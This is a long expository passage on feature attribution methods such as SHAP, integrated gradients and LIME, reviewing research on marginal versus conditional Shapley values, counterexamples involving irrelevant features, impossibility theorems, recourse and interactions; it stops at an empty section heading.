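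$$\phi_1=1,\qquad \phi_2=2+\tfrac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_3=3-\tfrac{\rho}{2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.8 these are 1, 2.4 and 2.6. Because $x_2$ then predicts $x_3$ well, it gets some of the credit for $x_3$'s larger coefficient.

The values 2 and 3 match the model's coefficients exactly, so whether they are "very wrong" depends on what the user wanted. Aas and colleagues report that their method comes closer to the true Shapley values than ordinary KernelSHAP does, but they take the conditional values as the true ones. The comparison therefore shows that their method estimates conditional values better, but it is not a reason to prefer either definition.

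Their other proposal is to sum the attributions within each group of dependent features. This removes the dispute in the example of the two equal features, because the pair gets 1/2 under either definition. The user loses the breakdown within the pair, which depended on the definition.

The conditional choice also needs a second model that predicts the absent features from the known ones for every coalition. Chen and colleagues list several approaches. Aas and colleagues try a normal distribution, a more flexible Gaussian copula and the observed data themselves, while others train a neural network. Any error in this second model affects the attributions, and a user can't tell from the attributions alone whether an effect comes from that error or from the model being explained. The marginal choice needs only a set of background rows, though the attributions vary somewhat with the choice of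 rows.

### Inputs that cannot occur

The marginal choice also has a drawback. To apply it to the two equal features, SHAP runs the model on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur. This does no harm when $f=x_1$, but many other models give the same outputs as this one on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and behave differently on the inputs that never occur.

| Model | Marginal attributions at $(1,1)$ | Conditional attributions at $(1,1)$ |
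|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $11x_1-10x_2$ | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

All four models make the same prediction for every case that exists, so their conditional attributions, which depend only on those cases, are identical. The marginal attributions also depend on the outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which the training data did not constrain. According to Chen and colleagues, Frye and colleagues object to marginal attributions because computing them requires evaluating the model on such "impossible data points".

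I would not call 5.5 and −5 wrong.

The two large, opposing values describe the formula accurately. An engineer would want to know that if a software fault set the second column to zero, the output for this case would jump from 1 to 11. But a doctor who only wants to understand predictions for real patients would see values that reflect situations no patient is in.

### Explaining the model or the data

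Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the user's goal. They recommend the marginal choice for understanding a particular model, and the conditional one when the model is only a means of learning about the world. They support each recommendation with an experiment.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking. The test favours the marginal choice by construction, because in a linear model a feature's marginal attribution is exactly the change in the output from moving that feature away from its average. But it does show that the gap is large when features are correlated as they are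 in real loan data.

For the second, they took gene measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking. If the Lasso drops a causal gene and keeps its neighbour, the marginal choice gives the causal gene no credit, while the conditional choice gives it a share. Chen and colleagues found that switching to an Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, also helps the marginal ranking, so a biologist can deal with the problem when choosing the model.

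Oddly, conditional attributions also depend on which features the analyst lists. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit and the other features received less, although the model was the same and did not use body mass index. They suggest this could help detect bias, since a model may rely on a sensitive feature through its correlates after someone has removed the feature itself. But in the table of four models, the conditional attributions are the same for $x_1$ and $x_2$, so they can't show whether a model uses the sensitive feature directly or through a proxy. Chen and colleagues also concede that a simple correlation analysis can find proxies.

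According to Chen and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues (2020) regard the existence of two rival versions as an irreconcilable problem for Shapley values. This seems too strong when the user has a definite question, as the loan applicant and the biologist do, but it is a fair criticism of an explanation that gives Shapley values without naming the value function.

### Causal Shapley values

Under the causal choice, the attributions of the two equal features depend on why they are equal. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or if something else causes both, setting $x_2$ to 1 does not change $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 also sets $x_1$ to 1, and each feature gets 1/4. The recorded data look the same in all three cases, so the analyst needs causal knowledge from another source.

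Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) credit this version to Heskes and colleagues (2020) and Jung and colleagues (2022), and give a way to compute it exactly in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*. They start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The outcome can be any variable in the graph, including a real-world event such as a student's admission.

The graph makes many coalitions redundant. If family income affects admission only through tutoring, then fixing both income and tutoring has the same effect as fixing tutoring alone. Witter and colleagues call a coalition irreducible if every member still has a path to the outcome that avoids the other members. Every coalition has the same value as one irreducible coalition. The algorithm starts with all the features and removes unblocked ones step by step, so it finds each group of equivalent coalitions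 without going through all $2^M$ coalitions. It then evaluates each group once and adds up the results with the right weights.

For a chain of 20 causes, each acting only through the next, the 1,048,576 coalitions fall into 21 groups, counting the empty coalition. If every feature has its own arrow to the outcome, no coalition is redundant and the method saves nothing. This is a serious limit for explaining predictions, because every feature a model uses has a direct arrow to the model's output. The savings are larger when the outcome is part of a sparse causal system.

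Hidden common causes can leave the effect of an intervention undetermined, even with unlimited data. Witter and colleagues prove that checking the $M$ interventions on single features is enough to show whether the graph and data determine all the coalition values, so the user doesn't have to check every irreducible coalition.

Witter and colleagues examined 156 data sets and found that the number of irreducible coalitions was often well below $2^M$. When their estimator could evaluate all of these coalitions, its error fell to the limit of machine precision. However, they learned the causal graphs from the data and treated them as correct. The experiments support the calculations, but they leave the effect of a wrong graph to future work.

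### An irrelevant feature with the largest Shapley value

When features are independent, the marginal and conditional choices do not conflict. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that Shapley values can mislead even then. Their main example is a decision tree with four binary features. Its output is 1 only if $x_1=0$ and exactly one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ is 1.

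For example, an alarm could have a mute switch, $x_1$, and three sensors. It sounds if the mute is off and exactly one sensor is on. The explained input is $(0,0,0,0)$, where the mute is off and no sensor is on, so the alarm is silent.

Marques-Silva and Huang define a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient.

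Fixing all three sensors at 0 guarantees silence, whether the mute is on or off. If any sensor is free to vary, it can come on and set off the alarm when the mute is off, as it is here. So the three sensors form the only minimal sufficient set, and the mute switch is irrelevant to this prediction.

To compute the Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang treat all 16 inputs as equally likely. The value of a coalition is the average output over the inputs that match it. For the mute switch, only the number of sensors already known to be off matters:

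| Sensors known to be off | Average output, mute unknown | Average output, mute off | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order the switch is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its Shapley value is the average of the four increases, $11/64$, or about 0.172. By completeness, the four attributions must sum to the output minus its average, $0-3/16$. The three sensors have identical roles and share the remainder equally, so each gets $-23/192$, or about −0.120, which is smaller in absolute value than the attribution of the irrelevant switch.

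This is consistent with the rule about unused features, because the model uses the mute switch for other inputs. The switch gets its credit from coalitions in which some sensors are unknown, where learning that the switch is off makes an alarm more likely.

In this example, one could reasonably defend the Shapley values by pointing to their signs. The switch has a positive attribution, so it pushes towards an alarm that did not happen, while the sensors push towards silence. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this reading because the switch plays no part in either keeping or changing the prediction. They also found functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign, so the defence fails for those functions.

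Conversely, a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) considers a function that outputs $x_2$ when $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1=0$. At $(1,1,1)$ the output is 1. Fixing both $x_1$ and $x_2$ guarantees this output, but fixing either alone does not, so $x_1$ is relevant. Its Shapley value is nevertheless zero, because adding $x_1$ to a coalition that contains only $x_2$ raises the average output by 1/4, adding it to one that contains only $x_3$ lowers it by 1/4, and the two effects cancel.

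### How often the rankings conflict with relevance

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features on all 16 inputs. They counted a function if the problem occurred for at least one input.

| Problem | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero | 11.90% |
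| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.90% |

The problems are less common when counted by individual prediction than by function. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 105,184 of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, or about 10%. An irrelevant feature outranks all the others, as in the alarm example, in about 0.16% of combinations.

Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public data sets with six to ten binary features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3.1% to 59.4% of inputs, depending on the data set, and for 31% of all 3,200 inputs. Wrong orderings therefore occur in trained models as well as in hand-picked functions. But these models are small and use only binary features, so the results provide little evidence of how often the problem arises with continuous data.

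*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, by Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), extends the result to larger functions by proving that functions with each of these problems exist for any number of features above two or three. Large models can therefore have these problems too, but the proof doesn't establish what proportion of them do.

In the same six data sets, the SHAP software ranked features in the same order as exact Shapley values for only 3.53% of inputs. This mismatch is due to estimation error. Better estimates would not fix the alarm example, because its Shapley values are already exact.

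### What the counterexamples establish

The simplest reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. A feature is relevant if it helps guarantee this particular output, whereas its Shapley value is how much learning it changes the expected output, averaged over all orders in which the features can be learned. Both answers are correct in the alarm example, where 11/64 is a correct average.

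Huang and Marques-Silva respond, with good reason, that advocates of Shapley values promised more than this. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. A reader would naturally take "the prediction" to mean the individual prediction being explained, and the counterexamples disprove the claim when it is read that way.

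The size of the conflict also depends on the value function. Suppose the mute is off in 90% of the background data instead of half. The switch's Shapley value falls from 0.172 to 0.034, because learning that the mute is off is less surprising. Each sensor's value becomes −0.124, so the switch now ranks last by magnitude. A milder form of the problem remains because the switch still has a nonzero attribution, but the earlier ranking came from treating all inputs as equally likely.

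Relevance also works best when the output is a class label. The borrower model from the first section predicted a default risk of 0.8 for someone with a missed payment and large debts. Both features are relevant because the prediction is guaranteed to be exactly 0.8 only when both are fixed. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.45. The missed payment alone puts the risk at 0.5 or more, which guarantees a refusal, so the debts are irrelevant to the decision. They still have a Shapley value of 0.2 for the risk score. An applicant who asks about the refusal should be told that clearing her debts would not have helped, but a lender who sets interest rates by the score has good reason to count them.

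A user cannot safely assume that the features at the top of a Shapley ranking guaranteed a decision, or dismiss a feature because its attribution is zero. The evidence supports this conclusion, but not Marques-Silva and Huang's broader one that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed". The values are still correct for users who want averages.

### Attributions that respect relevance

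Huang and Marques-Silva propose another score. They list all the minimal sufficient sets and rank features by how often they appear in them, giving more weight to smaller sets. All irrelevant features, and only those, then get a score of zero. However, the number of minimal sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

One can also keep Shapley's formula and change the value function. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the coalition $S$ is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient coalition insufficient, so no feature lowers $v$, and there are no negative contributions to cancel positive ones. A feature gets zero exactly when it never turns an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one, which is the same as being irrelevant. In the alarm example, the switch gets 0 and each sensor gets 1/3.

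This repair removes every conflict with relevance, so the counterexamples are evidence against combining Shapley's formula with average outputs when the user wants to know what guarantees a decision, not against the formula itself. However, the repaired attributions no longer have a sign or divide up the difference between the prediction and the average output. Huang and Marques-Silva also point out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for a broad class of logical circuits, so no fast algorithm can compute the attributions for these circuits unless P = NP. For decision trees, fast algorithms can decide relevance.

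Sufficiency is also a strict standard, since a single exception among millions of possible inputs makes a coalition insufficient, even if that input never occurs. In the example with two equal features, where $f=x_1$ and the input is $(1,1)$, only $x_1$ is relevant if all four inputs count, and the repaired attributions are 1 and 0. If only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ count, $x_2=1$ also guarantees the output, so both features are relevant and each gets 1/2. The user has to decide whether impossible inputs count, as when choosing between marginal and conditional values.

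## Proofs that attributions can fail to reveal how a model behaves

The counterexamples to Shapley values are particular functions, and a user's model may not be one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result about SHAP and integrated gradients. If the user knows only that the model belongs to a rich class, such as neural networks of reasonable size, then no way of reading the attributions for one input is guaranteed to predict how the output responds to a change in a feature any better than guessing would.

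People often use attributions to answer such questions. A hospital may want to know whether a network reacts to a watermark on an X-ray, and a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help her. Bilodeau and colleagues also quote a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

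### What the theorem rules out

For the watermark, a test is any rule that takes the attributions and answers "reacts" or "does not react", perhaps with the help of a coin flip. The test's *sensitivity* is its probability of answering "reacts" for a network that does react. Its *specificity* is its probability of answering "does not react" for a network that doesn't. Both probabilities can vary from network to network, so Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest value over all networks of the relevant kind. They prove that every test satisfies

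$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

A perfect test would score 2. A coin flip scores 0.5 + 0.5, and a test that always answers "reacts" scores 1 + 0, so a test can score 1 without using the attributions. The same limit applies to the loan applicant's question of whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output.

The theorem covers every method that has completeness and the narrower form of linearity, which concerns only models without interactions. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the explained input. It also assumes that the reference distribution (the background data for SHAP, the baseline for integrated gradients) has some weight outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, even if only from one training row.

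The other assumption is that the class of models contains functions that behave in each of the two ways near the explained input and continue as piecewise linear functions further out. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. They are a standard type of network, built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged.

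### Two opposite models with the same attribution

The proof takes two models that behave differently near the explained input and adjusts their outputs farther from that input until their attributions match. In a one-feature example, the explained input is 0, the baseline is 3, and the user asks about changes of up to 1 in either direction. Between −1 and 1, model A outputs $x$ and model B outputs $-x$, so raising the feature from 0 raises A's output and lowers B's.

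By completeness, the only feature's attribution is the difference between the outputs at $x=0$ and at the baseline, $x=3$. Beyond $x=1$, let A fall in a straight line from 1 to 0 at the baseline, and let B rise from −1 to 0. Both attributions are then 0. If a test answers "raises" with probability $p$ when the attribution is 0, it is right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1-p$. These two probabilities add up to 1 whatever rule the test uses.

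The shared attribution can have any value. If A falls more steeply, to −5 at the baseline, its attribution is 5, although A stays the same between −1 and 1. Any attribution is therefore compatible with any behaviour near the explained input. For SHAP, the same kind of adjustment changes the model's average output over the background data.

With several features, Bilodeau and colleagues build each model as a sum of functions of single features. Linearity gives each feature the attribution of its own function, and completeness fixes that attribution as before. These counterexamples contain no interactions, so the failure is separate from the problem of representing a joint effect with one number per feature.

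Considering only smaller changes to the input does not help, because one can adjust the models outside any neighbourhood, however small. The plain gradient at the explained input is 1 for A and −1 for B, so it distinguishes the two models. For small enough changes to a differentiable model's input, the gradient gives the right answer, while SHAP and integrated gradients are not guaranteed to.

### A quadratic model whose attribution has the wrong sign

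Wrong signs can also be common in a very small class of models. Take $f(x)=ax^2-x$, with $x=1$ as the explained input and a reference distribution that has mean 0 and mean square 0.6. Any complete method must give the only feature the output minus the average output:

$$\phi=f(1)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]=(a-1)-0.6a=0.4a-1.$$

The slope at the explained input is $2a-1$.

| $a$ | Attribution | Slope at $x=1$ |
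|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 5 |

For $a=1$, a user would be wrong to take the negative attribution as a reason to lower $x$, because raising $x$ raises the output. The attribution does correctly measure how far the output is from average, since the model outputs 0 for this input and 0.6 on average.

The signs disagree whenever $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5. If $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues allow any power $n\ge 2$ in place of the square and put the rate between 25% and 50% whenever the average of $X^n$ lies between 0.5 and 1. Their proof also assumes a mean of 0, but their statement omits this condition. With a mean of 0.7 and the same mean square, the attribution becomes $0.4a-0.3$, and the signs disagree only about 8% of the time, which is below that range.

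### Experiments on trained networks

Training might rarely produce models like these, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular data sets (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image data sets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each data set they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test inputs per network.

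To establish the right answers, the researchers moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range, using 20 altered copies of the input. The first task was to determine whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. The second was to determine whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of comparable changes. The tests compared a threshold with the attribution in the first task and with its absolute value in the second, and the researchers tried 40 thresholds.

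SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be simple enough for local slopes to be a good guide. Their version of LIME drew samples from a normal distribution around the input and used no bins, so the result may not apply to LIME's default software for tables.

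Some of the poor performance probably comes from how the tests used the attributions. In a linear model, for example, a feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative attribution whenever it is below its reference value, even though raising it raises the output. A test based on large positive attributions will therefore get many of these cases wrong, although dividing each attribution by the feature's difference from its reference value would recover the coefficient.

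This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, since no value lies below the minimum. The tests do match how some people use attributions, so the results are a fair warning to them, but weaker evidence that the attributions contained no useful information about these networks.

The image results are narrower than they might seem. The researchers evaluated each method on ten randomly chosen single pixels per image, but people usually look for regions in an attribution map.

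### Models and methods outside the theorem

The theorem is a worst-case result, guaranteeing that a class of models contains some on which a given test does badly. It does not establish how many there are or how often training produces them, and it may not apply to a user who knows more about the model. Linear models are exempt because a feature's coefficient can be calculated from its attribution, value and reference value, except when the value equals the reference value.

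The theorem also does not cover LIME, gradients or SmoothGrad, because they lack completeness, but they can still fail. LIME can give the only feature of a cubic model a coefficient of zero if the neighbourhood has the wrong width, and a gradient can miss a change in the model's output that starts a short distance from the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the result for SHAP with the marginal value function and leave the conditional value function to future work. The two functions are identical when a model has a single feature, so the examples above apply to both.

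The theorem requires a feature with more than a few possible values, so it also doesn't cover yes-or-no changes such as removing an eligibility criterion from a trial. Liu and colleagues' reading of near-zero values is still risky, because a feature's effects in different coalitions can cancel, as they did in Huang and Marques-Silva's example.

The theorem also concerns attributions for one input at a time. In a model with one feature, the SHAP attributions of two inputs differ by exactly as much as the model's outputs do, so comparing them shows how the output changes. But anyone who can compare the attributions could compare the outputs directly.

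### Querying the model directly

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues essentially propose that the user state the question precisely and then run the model on altered inputs. For the borrower with a missed payment and large debts, running the model once more without the missed payment shows that the predicted risk would fall from 0.8 to 0.3.

Finding out whether a network ever reacts to a feature within some range takes more queries. One draws $n$ random values from the range and answers "reacts" if any of them changes the output. The specificity is 1, since a network that ignores the feature never changes its output. To guarantee sensitivity, the user needs a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change, because otherwise a narrow spike could hide between the sampled values. For a change of at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in a range of length $\delta$, Bilodeau and colleagues give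 the sensitivity as

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

Suppose $L=1$ and the user is looking for a 1% change in output when a feature moves by up to 5%. Each query then has a 40% chance of finding the change, and five queries bring the sensitivity to 92%. If ten pixels of a watermark vary together, the chance per query drops to $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching a sensitivity above 90% would then take roughly 20,000 evaluations. With twenty pixels, it would take over 200 million.

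The formula is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the largest change isn't at the edge of the range. If the output reacts only when all ten pixels are close to the full 5%, the chance per query halves for each pixel, and the number of evaluations needed rises to about 22 million. Direct querying is therefore practical for questions about one or two features, but the number of evaluations grows quickly for larger groups. SHAP can also require many evaluations. In the experiments on tables, each explanation combined 500 sampled coalitions with 100 background rows, which can mean 50,000 evaluations.

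### Why useful advice sometimes has to jump

A loan applicant wants *recourse*, a change within her reach that would improve the decision. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) treat attributions as directions for such a change. They call an attribution method recourse sensitive if moving in the direction of its attributions can achieve a sufficient improvement wherever one is within reach, and robust if its attributions change continuously with the input, so that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical advice. They prove that for some continuous models no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

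The model $f(x)=x^2$ is enough to show the conflict. Suppose a person can move $x$ by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving right works from any starting point at or above −0.25, and moving left works from any point at or below 0.25. For its sign to indicate a direction that works, the attribution must be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though both would work.

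Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this one applies to every attribution method, including LIME. But the conflict arises only where the best direction switches, while their counterexamples can involve any explained input.

SmoothGrad gives $2x$ for this model, which is continuous but useless at $x=0$. Integrated gradients can fail over a much wider range of inputs. For $f(x)=e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0, the attribution at $x=2$ is −0.98. A person who wants a lower output and treats the negative sign as a direction would move left, towards the peak of the curve. The number is correct as a share of the prediction, because moving from 0 to 2 lowers the output by 0.98.

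Another example, inspired by Van Erven's trouble getting a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card, is a model that accepts a photo if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. For one rejected photo, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all gave every pixel the same attribution. Brightening or darkening the whole photo would not have increased the contrast, but darkening only the background would have.

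When the two properties conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would give priority to recourse, which seems right. Two almost identical applicants on either side of a dividing point may do best by moving in opposite directions. Their explanations should then differ sharply, so an experiment that counts every sudden change as instability will penalize a method for some good advice.

One way to avoid this is to give people several options at once. At $x=0$ an explanation could list both directions, and nearby people would receive overlapping lists. Another is to use models whose acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point between two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. The nearest acceptable input then changes continuously with the applicant's position. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition, but Fokkema and colleagues consider it very restrictive.

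### Why no linear explanation is accurate everywhere

LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and four related methods can all be described as fitting a linear model to the original one over some neighbourhood. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that they differ only in how they measure error and in the neighbourhood they use. The neighbourhood may consist, for example, of copies of the input with features switched off or with a little random noise added.

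They use this to derive what they call a no free lunch theorem. For any explanation, there is a neighbourhood in which its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best possible surrogate. This is because the explanation is itself one of the possible surrogates, so it must be at least that wrong at some point, and one can choose a neighbourhood that includes that point.

For the cubic $x^3-3x$, used earlier to illustrate LIME's neighbourhood width, every straight line is wrong by at least 2 somewhere between −2 and 2. The tangent at zero, $-3x$, is almost exact near zero but wrong by 8 at both ends. This limit is less damaging than Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because the error may be somewhere the user doesn't care about. If the model is linear, the theorem doesn't prevent one explanation from being accurate everywhere.

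Switching features on and off can also miss how a model behaves in between. For $f(x)=\sin(\pi x)$ at $x=1$, the output is 0 whether the feature keeps its value or drops to 0. LIME and KernelSHAP, used with zero as the absent value, would therefore give the feature an attribution of 0, even though the slope at $x=1$ is about −3.1.

Han and colleagues tested how much the neighbourhood matters in practice, using neural networks trained on data on life expectancy and home loans. They changed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction moved. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients were best.

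The choice of test therefore helped determine which method performed best. It also matters in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, who moved features slightly, a test that suits gradients. This test is reasonable if users want to know about slight changes, but it would be a poor way to judge SHAP for a user who wants to divide a prediction's distance from the average among its features.

### Explanations that do not narrow down the model

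*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when an explanation adds to what the user already knew. The definition starts with the functions that the model could be, given the user's background knowledge and the model's prediction for the explained input. The explanation is informative if keeping only the functions that would get the same explanation makes this set less complex. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels on randomly drawn points.

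By this definition, a gradient is highly informative if the user knows that the model is linear, because the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function. They no longer do if the function can deviate even slightly from a line. The function $x+0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ stays within 0.001 of the line $x$, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. They become informative if the user knows limits on how steep the function is and how quickly its gradient changes.

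SHAP uses the model's outputs over a much larger part of the input space, but it is still uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. With the marginal value function, the attributions depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite set of other points in tiny leaves, assign them any outputs, and still produce the given attributions, so the attributions do not show how the model behaves at those points.

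The result also holds for sums of deep trees that each use a single feature. SHAP works best on such models, because each attribution equals the output of that feature's tree minus the tree's average output. If the user knows a limit on the depth of the trees, SHAP becomes informative when one measures complexity on enough points, because a tree with a limited number of leaves can't fit everything. Günther and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for integrated gradients, which they say might behave differently because its path crosses a larger region.

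They conclude that users can deduce nothing tangible from such explanations unless the developer vouches for the simplicity of the model or the stability of the explanation. They also doubt that the explanations, as they stand, are suitable for the European Union's AI Act. The conclusion about what users can deduce goes further than the proofs. By completeness, a borrower with a predicted risk of 0.8 and SHAP attributions that sum to 0.6 can work out that the average risk is 0.2. This is information about the model, even if it does not reduce the complexity of the set of possible trees.

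A critic could also object that an explanation should account for one decision and doesn't have to help anyone reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods themselves depend on the model's behaviour on other inputs, so an explanation necessarily limits what the model could be doing on those inputs. This is a good reason to ask what users can learn about the rest of the model, but someone who only wants to divide a prediction among its input features may not need the answer.

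Whether a model counts as simple here also depends on what the user knows about it. A SHAP explanation of a tree of depth 5 is informative to someone who knows that the depth is at most 5, but not to someone who knows only that the model is a tree. Developers could therefore help by disclosing such limits. For gradients, they could also state a region around the input in which the explanation changes only slowly. Günther and colleagues prove that this is enough to make the explanation informative if the user also knows a limit on the model's steepness. But their definition does not measure how much an explanation adds. Disclosing that a tree has at most 300 levels meets it just as well as disclosing that it has at most three, though the higher limit would probably be of little use to a loan applicant.

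## Why one number per feature cannot show an interaction

The counterexamples of Bilodeau and colleagues contain no interactions, and interactions cause a further problem. SHAP and integrated gradients include interactions in their attributions, despite the common complaint that they and LIME ignore them. Both divide every joint effect among the features involved, so a reader can't tell how much of an attribution is the feature's own effect and how much is its share of a joint one. LIME's linear surrogate includes only the part of a joint effect that a linear fit can capture.

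### How each method divides a joint effect

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show how the division works for Shapley values. They first split the value function into pure effects. The pure effect of one feature is the change in output when it joins the empty coalition. The pure effect of a pair is what the pair adds beyond its two single effects, and a group of three gets what it adds beyond its single features and its pairs. For any group $S$ this is

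$$m(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L).$$

The Shapley value then gives every member of a group an equal share of the group's pure effect:

$$\phi_i=m(\{i\})+\tfrac12\sum_{j}m(\{i,j\})+\tfrac13\sum_{j<k}m(\{i,j,k\})+\dots$$

For the borrower, each feature gets its own 0.3 or 0.1 plus half of the pair's 0.2.

Integrated gradients also splits this joint effect in half, but it can split other joint effects unequally. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) uses a model with the term $x_1x_2^2$ as an example. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives one third of this term to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$, because $x_2$ is squared. The Shapley value gives each feature half.

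LIME's split of the joint effect depends on the neighbourhood width. Let $q$ be the weighted share of altered copies in which the other feature keeps its value. The borrower's slopes are then $0.3+0.2q$ and $0.1+0.2q$. With equal weights, $q$ is 1/2 and the slopes split the joint effect evenly. If the weight halves for each changed feature, $q$ is 2/3, and the joint effect adds a total of 0.27 to the slopes, although it is only 0.2. As the neighbourhood narrows, $q$ approaches 1 and LIME counts the whole joint effect twice. The linear model cannot reproduce the term $0.2(a-q)(b-q)$, which becomes fitting error.

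### Different models with the same attributions

A second lender uses the model $0.2+0.4a+0.2b$, which is the KernelSHAP surrogate from the first section and has no interaction. For the borrower with both marks, the original model and this one both predict 0.8, with attributions of 0.4 and 0.2. But removing the missed payment lowers the prediction by 0.5 in the original model and by 0.4 in the additive one.

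These two models belong to a large family. For any number $t$, the model

$$0.2+\bigl(0.4-\tfrac t2\bigr)a+\bigl(0.2-\tfrac t2\bigr)b+t\,ab$$

has the same prediction and the same attributions for this borrower, whether one uses Shapley values, integrated gradients or an equally weighted linear fit.

| Interaction $t$ | Risk with missed payment only | Risk with debts only | Drop from removing the missed payment | Drop from removing the debts |
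|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Clearing the debts would not change this borrower's risk in the first row, but would cut it from 0.8 to 0.2 in the last. Her explanation is the same in both cases. LIME's fit score differs slightly, with an $R^2$ of 1 for the additive model and 0.95 for the original, but 0.95 would probably reassure most users.

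Comparing explanations of different borrowers reveals more than a single explanation does. In the original model, the missed payment gets 0.3 for a borrower without debts and 0.4 for one with debts, whereas in the additive model it always gets 0.4. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) makes the same point about trees. If a tree has learned whether the product of two features exceeds a threshold, its SHAP value for one feature contains a term that depends on the other.

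When analysts plot a feature's SHAP values against the feature itself for many cases, vertical scatter at a given feature value suggests an interaction. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* plots systolic blood pressure this way, which interacts strongly with age, and finds very little scatter once the interaction effects are removed. The plot is less reliable with the conditional value function, because correlated features can produce scatter even in a linear model.

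### A light with two switches

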